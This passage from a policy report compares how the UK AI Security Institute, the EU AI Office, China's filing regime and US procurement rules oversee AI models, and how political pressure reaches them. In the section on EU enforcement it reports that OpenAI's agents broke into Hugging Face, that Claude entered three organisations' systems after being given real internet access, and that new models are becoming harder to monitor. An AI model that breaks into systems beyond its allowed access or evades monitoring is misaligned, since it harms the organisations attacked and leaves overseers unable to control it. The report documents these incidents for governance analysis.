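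The British government played down the request in public, while ministers privately tried to have it withdrawn. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the loss of Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models, including Astra. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

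When asked how long the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The US government seems to have needed no new law or formal order to restrict a foreign evaluator. British law did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to supply AISI, and both had good reason to please the White House, which had forced one of them to withdraw two models in June. AISI could not legally compel either company, so the British government had to negotiate.

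The same weakness could affect what AISI publishes. Mythos 5 was involved in the incident that AISI disclosed in August, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld the next version. Nothing indicates that the two events are connected, and the American request is enough to explain why Anthropic withheld the model. But until Politico's report, an outsider could not have ruled out that Anthropic was punishing AISI for bad publicity. Any tester that depends on voluntary access has to worry about losing it after publishing unfavorable findings, even if no developer ever makes that threat.

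### Closeness to ministers

AISI recovered its access because ministers cared about it and could raise the matter in Washington. A more detached body, such as a university laboratory, would have had much less help. AISI has been close to the centre of government for some time. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director, and in mid-2026 Jade Leung held a post at AISI while advising the prime minister. Transformer notes that AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

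After becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham brought AISI even closer to the centre of government. He merged its parent department into a larger business department and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This move was official and public, unlike the reported arrangement between CAISI and the White House, although AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November.

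According to the government announcement *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new office also contains an AI Taskforce that directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. The prime minister's office is therefore responsible for both finding dangers in AI models and getting more officials to use them. A report that a widely used model is unsafe could help the taskforce avoid a serious mistake, but it could also delay a programme the prime minister has promised.

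An adviser like Leung can explain a worrying test result directly to the prime minister. But she would also know which results would cause him political trouble, and might soften a finding or delay a test without being asked. There is no evidence that Leung did this, but because AISI has no statutory duty to publish, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it happened.

In November, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) gave Burnham their assessment of AI's growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He asked them to publish it on the day he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he quoted it in support. AISI had clearly influenced him, and the published letter still described its conclusion as "highly uncertain". But the letter also supported his plan to make AI safety the main subject of Britain's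 G20 presidency in 2027, so its publication gives outsiders little evidence of how he would handle a politically awkward assessment.

Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's attention. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). This may have been ordinary disorganisation during a change of government. Still, AISI risks little by keeping a committee waiting, because it answers mainly to ministers.

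People other than ministers also influence British AI policy. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah questioned a new appointment for Matt Clifford. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. ARIA does not run AISI, but the case shows how small the circle of experts is. AISI could still be close to the companies it tests even if it became more independent of ministers.

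### The promised AI bill

In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that Labour intended to make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory, so that leading developers would have to submit their models for testing before release. He was confident that Trump would not object. By July the government's emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator would check an AI system that diagnoses patients, but no industry-specific regulator is well placed to decide whether a general-purpose model is too good at breaking into networks.

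Kyle's proposal would have strengthened AISI's position against the White House's request, because a developer with a legal duty to supply AISI could have told American officials that refusing AISI access would break British law. The duty would be much less useful against a formal export control, because the developer would then have to break one country's law or the other's, or keep the model out of Britain. Compulsory access would not protect AISI from British ministers, who could still rewrite its remit by letter or keep its findings secret unless the law also dealt with those powers.

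Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker called for legislation that would write principles such as transparency and accountability into law and require businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI. On 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

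Burnham set out the principle on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, but for now he is asking companies to cooperate and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and outside IT providers. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The measures he described would not require an AI developer to give AISI a model.

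## The EU AI Office and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises AI developers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission fine a developer that refuses to give it a model. The fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). AISI has no such power, and a developer can refuse to give it a model without breaking the law. Neither AISI nor CAISI has its own statute, while the AI Office works under one that a president or minister cannot rewrite by letter.

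### Which approvals are licences

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with sensitive uses. Suppose a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of Heron, the invented model. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so once the rules apply, the company must check that the tool meets the legal requirements (a conformity assessment) before selling it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the law as it stood before the 2026 amendments, the company does this check itself, without an outside body. The same is true of most listed uses.

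The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A maker may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise the system must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation, often private, that a national government has approved for this work. The maker may choose any notified body, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient one. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as toys and medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which may also require an outside body.

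A compulsory certificate from a notified body works as a licence because selling the system without it is illegal, whereas a company that assesses its own system needs nobody else's permission. The Commission can require outside assessment for the other listed uses without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object.

Heron needs no approval, but its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If Heron is one of the most advanced models, the developer must also address systemic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office's main powers over the developer come from Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 92*; European Commission, *Article 93*).

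| Power | Condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline | Several requests since August |
| Evaluate the model, if necessary with its source code | The information supplied is insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
| Request measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" | None announced |
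| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine the developer | The developer has broken its duties or refused a request | None announced |

None of these is a licensing power, although a withdrawal could end Heron's sales in Europe. Heron stays on sale there until the Commission acts, so delay helps the developer, whereas under a licensing system an official can stop a model by leaving the application unanswered.

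A commissioner who wanted to punish Heron's developer would have to give reasons. The Act, in a passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives developers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety rules. Under those rules, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision takes effect, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the US export control. Protecting the developer would be much easier, because the Act allows the Commission to evaluate or restrict a model but never requires it to.

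### An office inside a political executive

The Act requires almost every body that supervises or assesses AI systems to be independent, but it does not require this of the AI Office. National authorities, which supervise most of the AI systems that the Office does not, must use their powers independently and without bias. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess and of those companies' competitors. This rule mainly protects against industry capture rather than political control, because the government that approves a notified body can also withdraw its approval.

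The AI Office has no comparable protection because it does not legally exist apart from the Commission. *Article 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces a definition of the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Act does not give the Office its own board or protect its head from removal.

National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the AI Office some protection against national ministers. It has no protection against the commissioners themselves, who also negotiate trade with the United States and want European businesses to use more AI. The Office, too, both promotes AI and tests it. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University,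 supports its work on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing models. AISI has been in a similar position since it moved into the British prime minister's office.

The democratic argument for this arrangement is that withdrawing a model used by millions of Europeans would mean deciding how much danger to accept, and Parliament can dismiss the Commission if it disapproves of the decision. But Parliament can only dismiss all the commissioners at once, and seems very unlikely to do so over a quiet decision not to investigate one company.

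### The scientific panel

The Act's main source of independent expertise is a scientific panel of 60 people, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in universities. They serve in a personal capacity, with published declarations of interests, and no country may have more than three members.

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The alert gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model, and the Commission may ask panel members to carry out the evaluation. An alert could make a danger harder to ignore, because officials would have a written warning from experts the Commission itself had chosen.

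But the panel cannot start an evaluation, demand access to a model or restrict one. If the Office receives an alert and does nothing, the panel cannot overrule it. According to the European Commission, members serve renewable terms of 24 months, so the Commission could decline to reappoint a member it finds troublesome. The panel's published list of members includes Abate, who also advises the Office directly.

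On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on AI systems escaping human control. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, which may be necessary for access to company secrets but would make it risky for them to complain in public if the Commission ignored their advice.

### The Omnibus and the postponed duties

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, said she opposed delaying the Act, although the Commission was already considering a delay (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, explaining that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice.

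According to the preamble to the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The preamble mentions "consultations of stakeholders" without naming them, so it does not show which companies or governments pressed hardest for relief.

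Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the European Union. The Omnibus moved the main date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these rules would have applied.

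Other parts of the Omnibus loosened the Act. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI rather than ensure it, and fewer systems count as safety components. The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements for some products if other EU laws offer equal protection, which gives a political executive more discretion over the rules.

But the Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it gave the AI Office new enforcement powers as well. The Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. If American pressure had been the main reason for the Omnibus, it would probably have postponed these powers above all, because they matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

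There was a practical case for the delay. Without official standards, every maker of a biometric system would have needed a notified body, and the national arrangements for approving those bodies were late. Honest companies might have had no legal way to sell their systems. But the Commission and the member states were partly responsible for these arrangements. Governments can weaken a law by failing to prepare for it and then citing that failure as a reason to postpone it. Nothing indicates that they did so deliberately here, but the delay still weakened the law.

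The Commission could not change the dates alone. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), advisory bodies published opinions on the proposal before Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the member states agreed on 29 June. The process took about eight months. By contrast, the Trump administration rewrote Executive Order 14409 in twelve days and never published the earlier draft.

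Because the AI Act is a statute, weakening its high-risk rules took longer and was debated publicly. That did not prevent the change, because a statute protects oversight from an executive acting alone, and here the legislature agreed to the delay. Elected representatives are entitled to change a law, but a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the original Act provided for.

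### Enforcement since August 2026

Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents before the new powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude had entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave it real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

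The AI Office had few people for this work. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It was adding another 38 people when enforcement began, according to the AP story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (KIRO 7, 2026).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their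 training data.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. The rule for general-purpose models seems stricter, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can also be fined for failing to respond.

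OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had publicly confirmed that it wanted information from the two companies. On 6 November it sent them more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

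Virkkunen explained the new questions to journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report is of limited use if the developer has not noticed the incident.

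KultureGeek reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions.

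Part of the reason may be legal, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because the agents were taking part in tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest, however, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over much of what happens before release, which is when CAISI and AISI are most useful.

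The Office may also have been unable to run its own tests. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities for examining advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted officials to be able to check these claims, and to follow their requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

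### Pressure from the United States

Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and AP reports that such large fines have irritated Trump.

The Commission has publicly refused to back down. In September its spokesman promised to enforce the AI Act in full and said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating, a reasonable answer to the charge that Europe is inventing a grievance. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to raise worldwide AI rules with American legislators,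 according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

If the White House asked developers to withhold models from the Commission, as it did with AISI, a company selling Heron in Europe could reply that refusing access might bring a fine under the Act. The Act would probably not help the Commission with a model that is not sold in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1 at its release, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. Washington could avoid the conflict by persuading the developer to keep the model out of Europe.

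The AI Act has so far prevented a delay to the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, because it fixed the date they began and changing that date would have taken a public vote. It offers much less protection against a Commission that prefers not to use those powers, since that decision needs no vote or published explanation. If the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic slip to January, outsiders will not know whether officials needed more time to study the replies or commissioners wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

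## Political content as a condition of approval in China and the United States

In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion can't be offered to the public until the government accepts its filing, whereas in the EU a general-purpose model stays on sale until the Commission acts against it. The Chinese criteria include respect for Communist Party doctrine. An American order of July 2025 also sets political conditions for AI models, but only for those that federal agencies buy. A company that fails to meet the American conditions loses the federal government, a very large customer, but can still sell to others.

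### Who must file in China

The basic rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. An earlier draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot clearly qualifies, because people can ask it about the news. It is less clear whether a public app that only edits holiday photographs does, and the wording gives the regulator wide discretion.

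Providers must file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing and the service itself with its provincial office, according to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Once a product is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

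Filing is a licence despite its name, because a provider that launches without it breaks the law. The regulator's 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI began with unfiled models. Local penalties that year mostly concerned harmful content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline under the regulator's guidance.

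Many services complete the filing process. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October and that local offices had registered another 955 applications. Only 64 services had filed by the end of 2023, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Foreign companies also file. A headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November. The regulator's notice doesn't give the number of applicants who failed or are still waiting, so it can't be used to calculate a rejection rate.

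### What a provider has to test

Since November 2025 providers have had a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally only recommended, and its detailed test methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". But it exists to support filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a filing or registration number. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the text, says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Some of the companies the standard applies to, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

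The standard defines safety by listing 31 risks. The first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. No item on the list mentions helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that CAISI and AISI mainly test for, although the item on national security might cover some of this.

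Other parts of the standard would be uncontroversial anywhere. Users must be able to stop a provider from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the setting is in a menu. Providers must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave.

The provider writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 to check whether the model's answers are acceptable, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. Without the last set, a provider could do well by making its model refuse everything. This set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.

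Providers must also test their training data and drop any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category covers 29 of the 31 risks, including the political ones. The table shows the main pass marks, with invented results for Heron.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Heron's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | 3,880 (97%): pass |
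| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable | 98.6%: pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 930 (93%): pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 945 (94.5%): pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%): pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 (7%): fail |

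Heron fails because it refused 21 harmless questions, above the limit of 15, and a model has to meet every requirement. Its developer could loosen the filter, but if Heron then refused 12 harmless questions and only 283 of the 300 it should refuse, it would fail again, because it has to refuse at least 95 per cent of those, which is 285.

Political questions count for more in the refusal test than in the test of answers. Three risks concern the state most directly: overthrowing the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. A provider that writes the minimum number of questions has 150 on these risks in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 75. If Heron answered all 75 unacceptably and everything else well, it would score 92.5 per cent and pass.

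At least 60 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank must cover the same three risks, or about 36 in a sample of 300. If Heron answered all 36 and correctly refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 88 per cent and it would fail. A provider could choose other proportions, but a model that freely discusses overthrowing the system has little chance of passing.

### What officials check

Regulators can use the same methods to test a model themselves. Their tests are less well documented than the provider's, but politics seems to matter a great deal in them. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that specialised teams from the Cyberspace Administration audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. In a report on its 2025 campaign, the agency praised companies for getting better at blocking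 "politically sensitive and pornographic content". A 2025 guide to AI emergencies puts serious breaches of socialist core values in the same class as mass data leaks. According to Mondaq, providers should report such an incident immediately if, for example, it affects more than 10,000 users.

The Cyberspace Administration is a Party body. Its website also carries the name of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which belongs to the Communist Party's central leadership. The same officials therefore serve both the state, which issues the approval, and the Party, whose doctrine is among the criteria. Because the test already includes political requirements, Chinese officials who apply them are doing their job properly, whereas a politician in Washington or London who wanted to influence a test might have to pressure the testers.

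### Chinese and foreign models on political questions

Pan and Xu measured how differently Chinese and foreign models answer political questions. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and pages that China had blocked on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each in separate conversations. Seven of the models dated from 2023. They tested the other two, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 2025.

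When asked political questions in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models' refusal rates ranged from zero to 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models in that comparison. BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's rates of complete inaccuracy were no higher than the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

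Chinese developers may have trained their models to avoid these subjects because the rules require it, or the models may have learned to avoid them from an already censored Chinese internet. To separate these explanations, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English, a language in which people write freely about Chinese politics. Refusals fell, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they were not simply worse at answering questions.

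The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it had the lowest refusal rate of the four models. This fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its low rate.

The results make deliberate restriction likely, but they don't show how much of it is due to the filing rules. Chinese internet companies censored their users long before 2023 and might have restricted their chatbots without a new law. A model that has learned to be evasive from Chinese text might stay evasive in English. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. All four Chinese models they tested are older than the current standard. Testing the same model shortly before and after its filing would give a clearer answer.

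Censored training data can also affect models that no Chinese official has approved. Fortune (2026), reporting on a study in *Nature* of Chinese media in AI training data, suggests that China's information controls may affect American models, though nothing shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. Because training data alone could have this effect, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeated Party narratives does not by itself show that a regulator told DeepSeek to include them.

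### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In American politics "woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order directs federal agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. Under "truth-seeking", the model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A developer could therefore apparently keep a slanted instruction if it showed that instruction to users.

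*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued it in December. The guidance applies to every large language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where he encourages agencies to follow it but does not require them to. It expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise.

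Vendors show compliance by submitting documents, and the guidance does not require any government test. At a minimum, the agency must ask for the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. It may also ask for the hidden instructions that guide the model, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Those changes would include any made to get through China's filing procedure or to comply with EU or California rules.

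The guidance contains no pass mark, so two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions about a model. A good score is also hard to define. According to Fortune, Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but on the company's own evaluation. An agency can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified.

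The administration argues that ideology makes models less accurate. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI outputs. The executive order gives the example of a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. It also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

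This is a reasonable defence of the principles as written. A government has to choose its software somehow, and people who use a benefits office's chatbot are entitled to accurate, non-partisan answers. The guidance is also milder than the order's title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that it uses the word "woke" only when naming the order.

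The main objection is that the administration is not neutral about which bias it wants to remove. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI, so a vendor that wants to keep its contracts will know to check its model's answers about DEI first. The Cato Institute was discussing model releases when it warned that a president could punish a "too woke" company, but the concern also applies to contracts.

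Trump also seems to want the order to reach beyond government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer may prefer to sell everyone the same one, in which case the government's preferences could affect what the public gets. A developer can avoid this by adding instructions only to the version it sells to agencies, and the guidance treats such instructions as a legitimate control.

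### How safety and politics come to share one procedure

A content test needs a list of unacceptable outputs, questions that might elicit them, a pass mark and an official who accepts the result. The procedure works the same way whatever is on the list. Under the Chinese standard, an answer that promotes terrorism counts as one failure, and so does an answer that harms the national image. The provider can use the same filter to prevent both. If Heron never receives a filing number, outsiders can't tell whether it failed over pornography, privacy or politics. The regulator can defend the procedure by pointing to the prohibitions that nearly everyone supports.

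Adding a political subject to such a test is easy. Under the standard, providers keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it weekly, and renew their question banks monthly. A newly sensitive event could therefore enter the test through a routine update, without a new law or a published decision.

The American guidance keeps political criteria out of the approval of models for the public. It does not cover rules for private uses of AI or the testing standards that agencies develop for general use, so it does not direct CAISI to test models for wokeness. But an agency could combine safety and political terms in one contract by requiring a developer both to take part in the review of frontier models and to follow the neutrality principles.

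The secret review under Executive Order 14409 is a greater danger. Its framework reportedly does not define "national security risk" clearly, so officials could count a model's political answers as one without telling anyone. CAISI's report on DeepSeek has already covered both national security risks and political answers in one evaluation.

Publishing the criteria limits political influence but does not eliminate it. China has published far more about its pass marks than the United States has about its frontier review, so developers can prepare for the Chinese test and anyone can see where doctrine comes into it. Fixed pass marks also make crude favouritism harder, since officials would struggle to explain why they rejected one developer and accepted a rival with a lower score. But Chinese officials still decide which answers harm the national image, and the courts that might review their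 decisions are also under the Party's leadership.

An American vendor has a better chance of contesting a political decision, because it can challenge the termination of its contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes draft terms from the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Under these terms, the government would have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause.

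A vendor can also claim that the government is punishing it for its opinions. Anthropic did this after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and won in California but lost in Washington. Because the Constitution protects free speech, the government has much less freedom to ban a model from the public market over its political answers than to decide what its own agencies buy. But a vendor with a lot of federal business may prefer to adjust its model quietly, in which case no court will examine what the government asked for.

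## Nuclear licensing and the removal of independent commissioners

The bodies that test AI models have little legal protection from the politicians above them. Congress gave much more to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. For fifty years, the law allowed a president to dismiss NRC commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one without citing any such cause. A year later, in a case about another agency, the Supreme Court decided that a president may do this.

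### Why Congress separated promotion from regulation

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The same commissioners funded reactor research, encouraged electricity companies to build plants, and decided whether those plants were safe, so a safety objection from their staff was a setback for their own programme. By the early 1970s some of the commission's scientists were complaining publicly that it had dismissed doubts about emergency cooling systems.

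Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Research and promotion went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, and licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five members, no more than three of whom may come from the same party. They serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year, so a new president would normally wait more than two years to appoint a majority. Stein stresses in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that only the commissioners, not their staff, can issue a reactor licence.

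The licensing process also has protections below the commissioners. Staff engineers write a safety evaluation of each proposed reactor, and a separate committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews important applications. People who live near a planned plant can challenge it at a public hearing. A president who wanted an unsafe reactor approved would therefore have had to win over three commissioners and risk the press reporting objections from the staff, the committee or local residents.

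Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent, and that this is not necessarily a problem. Congress writes the laws that govern it and sets its budget, and the president chooses which commissioner is chairman. In his view, the NRC must be independent of the nuclear industry, but its independence from the rest of the government has always been a matter of degree.

### The orders of 2025

The February 2025 order that extended White House review to independent agencies covers the NRC. Its commissioners must now send new safety rules to the White House before making them final. The White House may improve a rule, but readers of the published version may not be able to tell which changes came from engineers and which from political staff.

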